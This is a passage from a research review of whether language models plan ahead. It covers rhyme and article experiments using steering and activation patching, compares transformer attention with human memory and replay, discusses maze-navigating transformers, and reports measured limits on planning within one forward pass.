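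The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task, where they had to choose between "is" and "are" before stating the result of a subtraction, some calculated the right number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To find planning features, the researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun or responded mostly to texts containing it. They then intervened in two ways:

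- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero. It became less likely to write "an" where "an" was correct.
- Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by five. It became much more likely to write "an" where "an" was correct, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because "a" is more common and a model can choose it without these features. Setting random features to zero also sometimes hurt performance, but multiplying random features didn't improve it, so the result from multiplying features is more convincing than the result from setting them to zero.

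The planning features seem to influence the choice of article mostly through other features, including some that promote the articles. A simpler explanation would be that the direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the direction for "an", so that amplifying one promotes the other without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and the amplification made performance worse as often as better.

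A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case it wouldn't need to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is a much less natural unit. This is a reasonable reply, but in both tasks the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects, so the experiment shows backward planning only over the shortest possible distance.

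### Couplets in the same models

To write a rhyming couplet, a model has to prepare for a word further away. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a correct rhyme. They then traced how the larger models chose their rhyming words.

These models usually showed little sign of planning when they began the second line. Near its end, features that detect an approaching line ending in poetry became active and caused the model to attend to the end of the first line, where other features represented the sound to rhyme with. The model copied that information forward and used it to choose the last word. This is similar to a person improvising most of a line and then checking what it has to rhyme with.

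The researchers also steered the models toward a different rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activations of the original rhyme's features by −3 and added features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of forward planning, since the model succeeded only 60% of the time without steering.

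To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each second line and asked the steered model to complete it. They did this with lines the model had written under steering and with lines it had written normally. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the steered lines to fit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing those lines. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but apparently not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to produce.

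The largest models may plan short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer models as they continued simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". However, this depended heavily on how strong the steering was, and few outputs contained the word, made sense and led up to it.

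### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that didn't require a transcoder, so that they could apply it to many models. They studied 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten groups of rhyming words, they collected 105 first lines, 85 for calculating the steering directions and 20 for testing. To steer a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they added

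1.5 × (average activations for "pain" lines − average activations for "sick" lines)

to its activations at one token near the end of the first line. They used whichever layer and position worked best for each model.

All but two of the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one, and those two were poor at rhyming even without steering. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward rhymes for "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

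Changing the middle of the line shows backward planning only if the new words help the model reach the rhyme. Maar and colleagues checked this with a regeneration test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a new last word. One such line, "And stood for years, enduring every", had originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". With the first line gone, the prompt gave the model no reason to look for a rhyme. If the model still tended to choose words that rhyme with "brick", the remaining words of the second line must have made those words more likely.

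All 23 models chose words from the original rhyme group more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with one billion parameters, though it is weaker in small models.

This test may detect planning over only a word or two. When the researchers steered the brick couplet toward rhymes for "pain", the model's favoured ending became "sun and rain". "Rain" is easy to guess after "enduring sun and". The model might have written the rest of the line without regard to the rhyme, then prepared for it only near the end. This would fairly count as backward planning under the test, but it doesn't show that the rhyme shaped the line from the start.

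Maar and colleagues also asked questions whose answers needed different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering at the question mark changed both the noun and the article before it. This supports Hanna and Ameisen's finding that an upcoming noun can influence its article. It also extends the finding to much smaller models, but because steering supplied the plan, the result doesn't show that these models form such plans by themselves.

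### Two heads that carry the rhyme

Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. They steered the model at the line break and measured how much its next-token scores shifted from the original continuation toward the steered one. They then patched the outputs of these two heads from the steered run into an unsteered run.

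In the brick couplet, the model originally scored "every trick" 2.6 points above "sun and rain". Steering put "sun and rain" ahead by 5.48 points, a shift of 8.08. Replacing the outputs of the two heads put it ahead by 4.61, a shift of 7.21, or 89% of the shift from steering. Across four couplets, replacing these outputs recovered between 59% and 93% of the shift from steering.

The researchers chose these couplets for close study, at places where steering made a large difference. Recovering most of the shift also doesn't always change which continuation the model prefers. In the couplet with 66% recovery, the model still preferred its original continuation by about one point.

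Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the model's choice of words only near the end of the second line. This fits the idea that much of the preparation for a rhyme happens late in the line.

### The rhyme word or the line break

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, usually in the early layers. In those layers, the activations at a word may represent little more than the word itself, so steering there could have much the same effect as changing "sick" to "pain" in the prompt. Such a change would alter the rhyme even in a model that looked back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme.

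Ma and Rui therefore distinguish between a model that keeps retrieving information from the rhyme word and one that has moved that information to the line break. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "doom" or "dread". They patched activations from the "dread" version into a run on the "doom" version, one position at a time, and checked whether the second line rhymed with "dread". They used five such pairs and generated 20 completions for each pair at every layer.

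In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the last word (the rhyme word) worked well in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Replacing them at the line break started to work at about the same depth and worked best at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the new rhyme (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). The researchers call this a handoff from the rhyme word to the line break.

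No other model they tested showed a handoff, even though probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. The difference is clearest when they replaced the activations at every layer at once:

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word | New rhyme after replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

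Five attention heads carry most of the information in Gemma-3-27B's handoff. Replacing any one of them had no measurable effect. Replacing all five, using only the change that came from the rhyme word, produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

The difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large enough to be convincing despite the small number of prompts. Maar and colleagues, using different prompts and a different method, also found that steering at the line break worked well in this model. Besides this model, they found a pronounced effect at the line break only in versions of Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

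However, Ma and Rui included the first few words of the second line in their prompts and scored only the rhyme at its end. Their experiment shows where a model stores the information it uses to rhyme, but not whether that information influenced the words in between.

### Early commitment in small models

Before *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin published *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which seemed to find the Anthropic result in two very small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It used a poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose fourth line lacked only its last word. Suppressing features for words like "about" and injecting "around" raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%, but only at one position.

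Jacopin argued that the models commit to an answer in their early layers and don't correct it in later ones, and called this pattern prolepsis. Injecting a contradictory feature in the later layers did not reverse the choice. The same pattern appeared when Llama recalled facts, but the attention heads involved were mostly different.

"Early" here means early in the computation of a single token, not that the model chose a word several tokens ahead. The prompt ended just before the rhyme, so the model had no intervening words to adapt. The only position that affected the rhyme was also the end of the prompt, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it was the line break. A July 2026 correction acknowledges this and reports that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

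The evidence for a special commitment mechanism is also weak. Gemma's rhymes fell from two in ten to none when its last four layers were skipped, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Jacopin acknowledges that networks of this type may tend to preserve any strong signal, in which case failing to reverse a choice would have little to do with planning.

*Planning or Improvisation?* gave small models more opportunity to plan by asking them to write the entire fourth line. Jacopin steered them at the line break before that line and collected 8,640 lines from three models, using four combinations of model and transcoder. In one version of Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's ending didn't change to rhyme with it. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the original word.

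This may have happened because Jacopin selected features by the words they promote. Such a feature would tend to make the model write its word immediately, whereas a planning feature would have to affect a word written later. A further experiment avoided this problem by replacing all of Gemma's activations at the line break, rather than selected features, with those from a nearly identical poem whose third line ended on a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance.

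The result is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't depend on the line break for its rhyme. But the original rhyme word was still in the prompt, and the model could have attended to it at any later point. Jacopin says the experiments failed to find the Anthropic result in small models, which is a weaker claim than saying those models never plan.

### "Mouse" in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has since repeated part of the original experiment on a newer and more capable model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The first copy earned a higher reward when its description allowed a more accurate reconstruction.

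At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and used the difference between them to steer the model only at the line break. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The intervention matters because the descriptions are unreliable. Anthropic's shorter announcement of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example of a description that quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. A mention of "rabbit" would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but editing it changed the rhyme, which shows that the description had captured something the model uses.

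Steering worked only about half the time, however, and some results were odd, such as a line ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". One successful line, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", begins with the same five words as the original. The experiment therefore provides evidence of forward planning but little evidence of backward planning. The couplet had also been public since 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have memorized its ending during training.

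### Why planning can seem both universal and rare

The table shows how much the tests differ.

| Source | Models | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 experiment | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress or inject planned words at the line break | Forward and backward planning, in some poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Suppress or amplify features for the coming noun | Planning over one word, reliable only at 14B |
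| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Swap rhyme features at the end of the first line | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Steer near the end of the first line or question, then regenerate rhyme words | Planning is universal but weaker in small models |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, 0.6B–70B | Replace activations at the rhyme word or line break | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |
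| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B–2.6B | Steer or replace activations at the line break | No sign of a plan there |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Edit a description of the line break | Forward planning in one couplet |

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Maar and colleagues say that Qwen3 32B plans, while Ma and Rui say it has no planning site at the line break. But both teams could redirect its rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues treat the representation there as a plan, whereas Ma and Rui describe the model as conditioning on the rhyme word.

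Ma and Rui's description seems to fit this part of the evidence better. The word "fright" at the end of the first line comes earlier in the text, so a model that uses it to choose "night" hasn't necessarily represented any future word. If conditioning on earlier text counted as planning, nearly everything a language model writes would be planned. But a model might form a plan while writing the second line, as the features for "night" suggest, and a test at the line break would miss it.

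The teams also report different results on backward planning. Maar and colleagues found evidence of it in every model they tested, including the Qwen3 models in which Hanna and Ameisen found little. Differences between their tests may explain this. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the second line was the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued to steer the model toward the new rhyme. The steering may have influenced the last word so strongly that a line that led up to that word well could add little. Running both tests on the same set of lines would show whether this is the reason.

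The experiments suggest that even small models can adapt a word or two to what comes next. There is much less evidence that they choose a rhyme and then build a whole line toward it. The clearest examples of that come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, and the researchers didn't measure how often its lines suited their new endings better. A model that chooses an earlier word because of a later one is looking ahead, whether it adapts a word or two or a whole line. Haiku also represented two possible endings at once, but the researchers didn't show that it compared them, so this falls short of search.

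### Beyond a single line

Every plan in these experiments concerns one line of verse or one short answer. Nobody has used these methods to show that a model selects the end of a paragraph and writes toward it, or that it pursues a goal through a long task. The planned item is also nearly always a single word or sound, which makes it easy to find and replace. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could instead trace what leads to a broader action, such as refusing a request, but this would first require finding a direction in the activations that represents the action.

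A method that detects one kind of plan, such as a rhyme, may miss another, such as the answer to a question. The two attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and they expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with cases common in training.

Model size is another reason for caution. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the small models in *Planning or Improvisation?*. Planning generally increases with size in these experiments, but Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, so differences in design or training must matter too.

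One possible difference is whether a model has to continue from its own mistakes during training. In ordinary training on text, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so a failure to plan affects only one token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might encourage planning more, because a bad early choice then makes the rest of the answer worse. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, which fits this idea. But the tuned models were also better at rhyming, and the experiments didn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other kinds of tuning.

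## Do transformers plan with the same parts they use to recall their context?

When a language model finishes a couplet, some of its attention heads copy information from the end of the first line. This is a form of recall, and in some models it also prepares for a word several tokens away. Transformers are therefore useful for studying whether memory and planning share parts.

### Attention as a kind of memory

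*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) argues that attention and human memory follow similar principles. Each stored item has a key, which is its address, and a value, which is its content. To retrieve something, the system compares a query with every key and returns a mixture of the values, weighted toward the best matches. The paper likens keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find a subject but contains none of the text about it.

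In a transformer, a query **q** retrieves

Σₙ αₙ**v**ₙ, where αₙ = exp(**q** · **k**ₙ / √*D*) / Σₘ exp(**q** · **k**ₘ / √*D*)

Here **k**ₙ and **v**ₙ are the key and value of item *n*, and *D* is the length of each key. With two stored items whose scaled match scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the result is mostly the first item's content. Near the end of a couplet, a query might match a key that marks the end of the previous line, and the value might hold the sound to rhyme with.

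Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain stores keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the neocortex. *Perspective* (2026) describes recent models with the same division, but also a proposal that circuits between the cortex and the thalamus perform attention-like retrieval from short-term memory. Attention may therefore resemble working memory as much as episodic memory. The comparison is also very broad, because any linear layer trained by gradient descent is mathematically equivalent to a key-value memory of its training inputs, as Gershman and colleagues explain. Having this form therefore doesn't distinguish one component from another.

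The distinction is still useful for thinking about reuse, which could mean that plans and memories have similar values (content reuse) or that the same heads match queries to keys for both (machinery reuse).

### Induction heads and human recall

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison more specific by studying induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a text contains "cat table" and later "cat" again, an induction head makes "table" more likely to come next.

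People do something similar in free recall, where they study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before. A standard explanation, the context maintenance and retrieval model, says that people associate each word with a slowly changing context:

new context = *ρ* × old context + *β* × input from the current word

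If *β* is 0.7, *ρ* is about 0.71. The current word then has a weight of 0.7 in the context, the previous word 0.5 and the one before that 0.36. Neighbouring words have similar contexts, so recalling one helps a person recall the others. A word affects only the contexts that come after it, which explains why recall tends to move forward.

Ji-An and colleagues showed that this memory model has much the same structure as one type of induction circuit, in which one head finds where the current word appeared before and another retrieves the word that followed. They gave 12 language models a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to tokens at different distances from the earlier match. The memory model fitted the top induction heads with an average error of 0.05 to 0.12, depending on how many heads they included, compared with about 1 for a bell-shaped curve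 with the same number of adjustable parameters.

The memory model also fitted some heads that attend to earlier copies of the current word instead of the words that followed those copies. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a head is an induction head, let alone an episodic memory.

To test whether the heads matter, Ji-An and colleagues removed the 10% that best fitted the memory model and measured how much each language model's predictions improved between the 50th and 500th token of ordinary texts. In most models, predictions improved less than when they removed the same number of random heads. They caution that other heads can compensate for missing ones, and that the removed heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory.

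### Where the resemblance weakens

Later work, mostly from one group at Indiana University, supports the role of induction heads in recall but finds less resemblance to human memory. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained small GPT-2 models and found heads that favoured nearby, recent or early tokens, as human memory does. But the heads' attention to nearby tokens fell off gradually only in the forward direction. The models tended to repeat a sequence in order until the researchers ablated the induction heads.

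*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested models with seven to nine billion parameters. It gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated the middle word, and measured which word the model predicted next. People would be somewhat likely to recall any of the repeated word's neighbours, but most of the models favoured only the word immediately after it. Llama showed little preference.

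This is consistent with the findings of Ji-An and colleagues, who fitted raw attention scores. A transformer converts those scores into weights with an exponential function, which can turn a gradual preference into a sharp one, so human-like scores inside a head don't necessarily produce human-like recall.

Bajaj and colleagues also had models copy lists of 14 letters after seeing worked examples. The instruction-tuned Llama model normally followed one letter with the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. This fell to 0.28 when they ablated 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 when they ablated 50 random heads. When they ablated 100 heads, the probability was 0.12 for induction heads and 0.21 for random heads, so the choice of heads no longer made much difference. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), an earlier paper from the group, also found that induction heads mattered more than random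 ones for recalling items in order.

These experiments are good evidence about which heads transformers use for recall, but they didn't test planning.

### A transformer that navigates from memory

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) comes closest to showing how a transformer plans with its memory. The researchers trained three-layer transformers to navigate unfamiliar environments. A network first received a record of exploration, with one token per move containing the state, the action taken there, the resulting state and any reward. A final query token gave the current state, and the network had to choose the best move. Its weights didn't change at test time, so it could learn about a new environment only from these stored tokens.

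Information could pass from the stored tokens to the query but not back, so nothing the network computed in the stored tokens could depend on where it would later have to start.

There were two kinds of environment, and the researchers trained separate networks for each:

- **Grid.** An open five-by-five grid contained one hidden reward. The network could move up, down, left or right.
- **Tree.** A maze of branching corridors had seven levels and 127 states, with the reward at the end of one branch. The network could move to the left or right branch, or back toward the root.

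Each state was represented by ten random numbers, which were new in every test, so the network couldn't recognise a place from training. In the grid, it often went straight to the reward when the exploration record contained only one visit to it. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the network took the shortest route in over 60% of simulations, compared with 2% expected by chance. These shortcuts often passed through states that were not in the record.

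### No sign of a route at the moment of choice

A network that planned its route at the moment of choice would need information about the states between its position and the goal. Fang and Rajan tested for use of this information in two ways, first by estimating how much each stored transition influenced the chosen move. In both environments, transitions near the current state and near the goal had the most influence, and those in between had little or none.

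Fang and Rajan also masked parts of the record by preventing the query from attending to any token that involved a particular state. Masking the intermediate states did no harm. They conclude that the network doesn't plan a path in the usual sense when it chooses.

The influence scores are weaker evidence than they appear because they reflect only how much the recorded actions mattered. The researchers calculated them by comparing the record with a version that had its actions blanked out. A network that linked transitions by their states could therefore depend on the middle of the route without the scores showing it. Masking also blocked only the query's access to those tokens, so other stored tokens could still use them.

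The network didn't seem to rely on a stored value for each state either. In the tree, a probe could decode a state's value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the network from the root.

### A compass in the grid

Fang and Rajan infer that the grid network first combines neighbouring transitions into a map, then calculates the angle from its current position to the reward, and finally moves in the direction closest to that angle.

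Suppose the network is in column 1, row 1, and the reward is in column 4, row 3. The reward is three squares to the right and two squares up, about 34° above horizontal. This is closer to 0° (right) than to 90° (up), so the network moves right.

By the second layer, probes could decode both the network's position and the angle to the reward from the query. Masking tokens had an effect only in that layer, and only when the tokens were near the current state or the reward. The stored tokens also encoded their own positions and angles, although the network wasn't trained to represent either.

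This strategy uses a representation of a future state, the goal, but apparently not the steps toward it. It works because the grid is open. It would probably fail in mazes like those Pereira and colleagues gave their mice, where the shortest route can first lead away from the goal.

### A marked path in the tree

Direction is of little use in the tree, but only six of the 127 states require a left or right turn. These six are on the path from the root to the reward. In every other state, the best move is back toward the root.

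The tree network seems to use this by connecting stored transitions backward from the reward to the root and tagging those on that path. When it has to move, it reads the correct turn from a tagged transition involving its current state. If there is none, it moves toward the root.

For example, the root of a smaller tree might lead left to A and right to B. A then leads left to C and right to D, where the reward is.

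| Current state | Tagged transition | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Root to A | Left |
| A | A to D | Right |
| B | None | Back to the root |
| C | None | Back to A |

It doesn't matter whether the record shows a move from the root to A or from A back to the root, because the stored tokens also encode the action that would reverse each move.

Several results support this account. Probes could decode from a stored token whether it lay on the path. When the researchers let the query in the last layer attend only to tokens involving its current state, the network performed just as well. It still performed well when they further restricted the query to tokens on the path, but did worse when they allowed only tokens off the path. Path information appeared first in tokens near the reward and tokens far from it, then in the tokens between, as we would expect if the network was joining transitions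 together.

But Fang and Rajan inferred both algorithms from probes and masking. They didn't move a tag to another branch to see whether the network would turn there. They also ran the main analysis only on the best of several trained networks for each task, although the pattern of influence was similar in a tree network with six layers.

### Planning before the question

Fang and Rajan describe the network's strategies as neither model-free nor model-based. This seems right for the grid, but the tree network is harder to classify. To tag the correct transitions, it has to work backward from the reward using information about which state leads to which. This is a large part of planning, and the network does it before it receives its current state.

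If so, masking the middle of the route does no harm because the stored tokens near the current state already contain the result. A researcher who looked for future steps only at the query would find almost nothing. To find this kind of planning, researchers also need to probe the tokens that hold a model's context and change them before the model chooses.

### Planning during rest in people

People may also do some of their planning in advance. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018), 24 people in a brain scanner learned which of two first choices led to a larger reward. Each led to a different second stage, where they chose again and received money. They then revisited only the second stage. In some blocks, the rewards there had changed so that the other first choice was now better.

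Participants had three 30-second rests during this phase, before returning to the first choice. The first stage always used a different kind of picture from the second, such as a face instead of a scene, so the researchers could look for brain activity related to the first stage during the rests. People with more of this activity were more likely to switch to the better choice when the rewards had changed (a correlation of 0.54), but there was no significant relationship when the rewards hadn't changed (−0.13).

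This fits the idea that people used the rests to connect the new rewards with the earlier choice. However, the scans detected a category of picture rather than a sequence of steps, and the researchers didn't disrupt the activity to see whether people then failed to switch.

*The roles of online and offline replay in planning* (Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues, 2020) found a different pattern in 40 people. Those who adapted well to changes in the task showed more replay while doing it. Less flexible people showed more replay during rest, mostly of routes they had previously preferred. The researchers suggest that replay during rest may store a fixed policy for what to do in each state. The two results are compatible if resting helps people store a decision in advance. That decision would be useful if the rewards had changed before the rest, as in Momennejad and colleagues' experiment, but out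 of date if they changed afterwards.

Evidence from magnetic recordings, which Eldar and colleagues used, also needs some caution. Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, found no replay while people rested after learning. When they inserted artificial replay into earlier recordings, their method could detect it only if it occurred more than once a second. Their null result is therefore weak evidence that replay was absent. The study also raises doubts about how reliably similar methods can relate replay during rest to behaviour, although Eldar and colleagues used an older version of the analysis. Momennejad and colleagues used functional MRI, so this problem doesn't apply directly to their study.

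### Do plans reuse the content of memory?

The best evidence for content reuse in transformers comes from the features for planned words. Hanna and Ameisen found that the "accountant" feature that helps a model choose "an" seems to represent the word in general, not only when the model plans to write it. In Spanish, the features for a planned noun responded to its English translation, even though English nouns lack the grammatical gender that the model needed to choose between "el" and "la".

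Maar and colleagues describe a similar feature in Gemma 2 9B. It responds to words ending in "-ight" and to the line break before a line that will end with that rhyme, but not to the line break after the couplet. The feature therefore seems to represent the sound both when it is present and when it is planned. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to line breaks, so this overlap may not be common.

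These findings resemble the test of applying a probe for present things to planned ones, because the features came from a general dictionary, not from examples of planning. But the way Hanna and Ameisen selected features favoured this result, because a code used only for plans could easily fail both criteria. They also found similar features by hand, which makes this less of a concern.

A model can also reuse content without recalling it from the context. The word "accountant" doesn't appear in the prompt about financial records, so the model must get it from general knowledge. This is closer to the role of semantic memory in imagining the future than to recombining remembered events.

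### Do plans reuse the machinery of memory?

The evidence on shared parts is weaker. In the chess network Leela, the attention heads that connect squares a rook's move apart also seem to help work out what a rook could do after a future move. This suggests that the network uses the same parts for present and future moves. But the network receives the whole board as input, so these heads process the current position and don't retrieve an earlier one.

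The heads that carry rhyme information are more relevant because they retrieve something from earlier text, although some may only retrieve the word to rhyme with. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B are a better example of reuse because they move the information to the line break, before the second line begins. No one has shown that these heads also help the model recall earlier words when it has nothing to plan.

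In one comparison, Llama 3.2 1B used mostly different attention heads for rhyming and for recalling facts, which is some evidence against shared parts. But the facts came from training, not from the prompt, and the model showed no sign of planning its rhymes.

Fang and Rajan's tree network is a more promising case. To connect two transitions, it has to find one that begins where another ends, which is much like what an induction head does. The same heads might therefore recall what followed a state and build a path from it. This is only a guess, because Fang and Rajan didn't identify the heads that make the connections or give the network a separate recall task.

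The table shows which comparisons each experiment included.

| Experiment | Recall tested separately? | Planning or look-ahead tested? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji-An and colleagues, memory-like heads | No, general use of context | No | Random heads |
| Bajaj and colleagues, induction heads | Yes | No | Random heads |
| Fang and Rajan, maze networks | No | Yes | Masking tokens on and off the path |
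| Hanna and Ameisen, word features | No | Yes | Random features |
| Maar and colleagues, two rhyme heads | No | Yes | Question answering |
| Ma and Rui, five rhyme heads | No | Yes | Random heads |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess heads | No | Yes | Heads for other pieces |

Only the question-answering comparison used a second task, and that task also involved preparing for a later word. None of these experiments compared planning with both recall and a task that needs neither. There is fairly good evidence that some language models represent planned words the same way they ordinarily represent those words. Planning could plausibly also use the parts used to recall context, but these experiments don't establish that.

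### Testing recall and planning together

A direct test of whether planning and recall use the same parts would apply the three-task ablation described earlier to a single model. A version of the maze transformer would suit this test because it could answer different questions about the same record. The recall question might be which state followed a left turn at A, and the planning question would be which move from A is best. The control question could be one that depends only on the query, such as which of two groups A's numbers belong to.

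The original network has only 12 heads, so a random set would often include heads chosen for their role in recall. A larger network would make the comparison fairer. The researcher should also ablate connections between stored tokens separately from connections to the query. If the network plans in advance, ablating the connections between stored tokens should harm planning even when the connections to the query are intact.

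Bajaj and colleagues' letter lists could measure recall in a language model, and couplets could measure planning. But a model that can't retrieve the first line's last word will fail to rhyme whether or not it plans, so the researcher would also need to measure whether the words leading up to the rhyme still fit it.

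## Where does the comparison between human memory and neural networks fail?

A neural network's memory only partly resembles the memory people use to imagine the future, but experiments that test recall and planning in one network rely on that resemblance. Brains and networks differ in what they store, how long they can compute before acting, whether they place themselves in time, why recall and planning might share parts, and what their plans contain. Each difference makes some of the evidence harder to interpret, and researchers can compensate for some differences better than others.

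### Knowledge without episodes

People have both episodic and semantic memory. Training adjusts a network's weights slightly after each batch of examples, so the weights mostly capture what many examples have in common. A language model can reproduce some famous passages, but it has no general record of the texts it was trained on or when it was trained on them.

D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2026), in *GENESIS*, built a computer model of human memory with separate parts for semantic and episodic memory. The semantic part is a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of coloured digits. The episodic part stores each episode as a key and a value. The value is the compressed picture, and the key combines a more compressed version of it with a code for when the picture appeared.

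A language model's weights resemble the first part. Its context window, the text it can currently read, is the closest equivalent to the second, because attention also retrieves values by matching keys. Leela has no context window, since it receives a single position.

This weakens the test of familiar parts in new combinations. D'Alessandro and colleagues withheld one pairing of digit and colour from training, such as a red 5, and then had the semantic network generate it without using the store of episodes. In 50 such experiments, separate classifiers accurately recognised the withheld pairings. A navigation network that joins familiar corridors into a new route could likewise be using general knowledge of the maze, so its success wouldn't show that it recombines anything like memories of events.

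Ablating retrieval heads is also informative only if the network has something to retrieve. In a language model, researchers can ensure this by putting the necessary facts only in the context and using random labels, as Fang and Rajan did for their mazes, so that the weights can't supply the answer. This method doesn't work for Leela, where researchers can test only whether planned moves share a code with the pieces now on the board. That limit may not matter much, because people, too, can sometimes make sensible choices about the future without episodic memory, as K.C. showed.

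### A fixed number of layers

A person facing a hard decision can keep thinking, but an ordinary transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token, however hard the problem is.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses this limit as a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one human-readable point, such as a token, and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. For example, adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

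For Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper limit of

11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, the limit is 11,662, and doubling the length of a text adds only 20. These are steps of arithmetic, and one step of planning may need a great many of them.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many planning steps fit into one forward pass. Each puzzle lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, where branches of equal length spread from a centre. The model has to name the first point on the branch that leads to a target. If the branches are A–D–G, B–E–H and C–F–I and the target is H, the model has to link H to E and E to B, then answer "B". They left out branches of length two because an induction head could solve those by copying the target's neighbour.

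| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branch it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Training from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models that wrote out their steps | Training on written steps | 20, the longest tested |

The standard for the first three rows is lenient, because a model passed if it did better than guessing with at least one number of branches. Writing out the steps made the task easy enough for the models to learn in only 20 training updates. The models in the table are no longer the newest, but the difference between three steps and seven is small compared with the difference in the models' sizes.

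### How much planning moves into text

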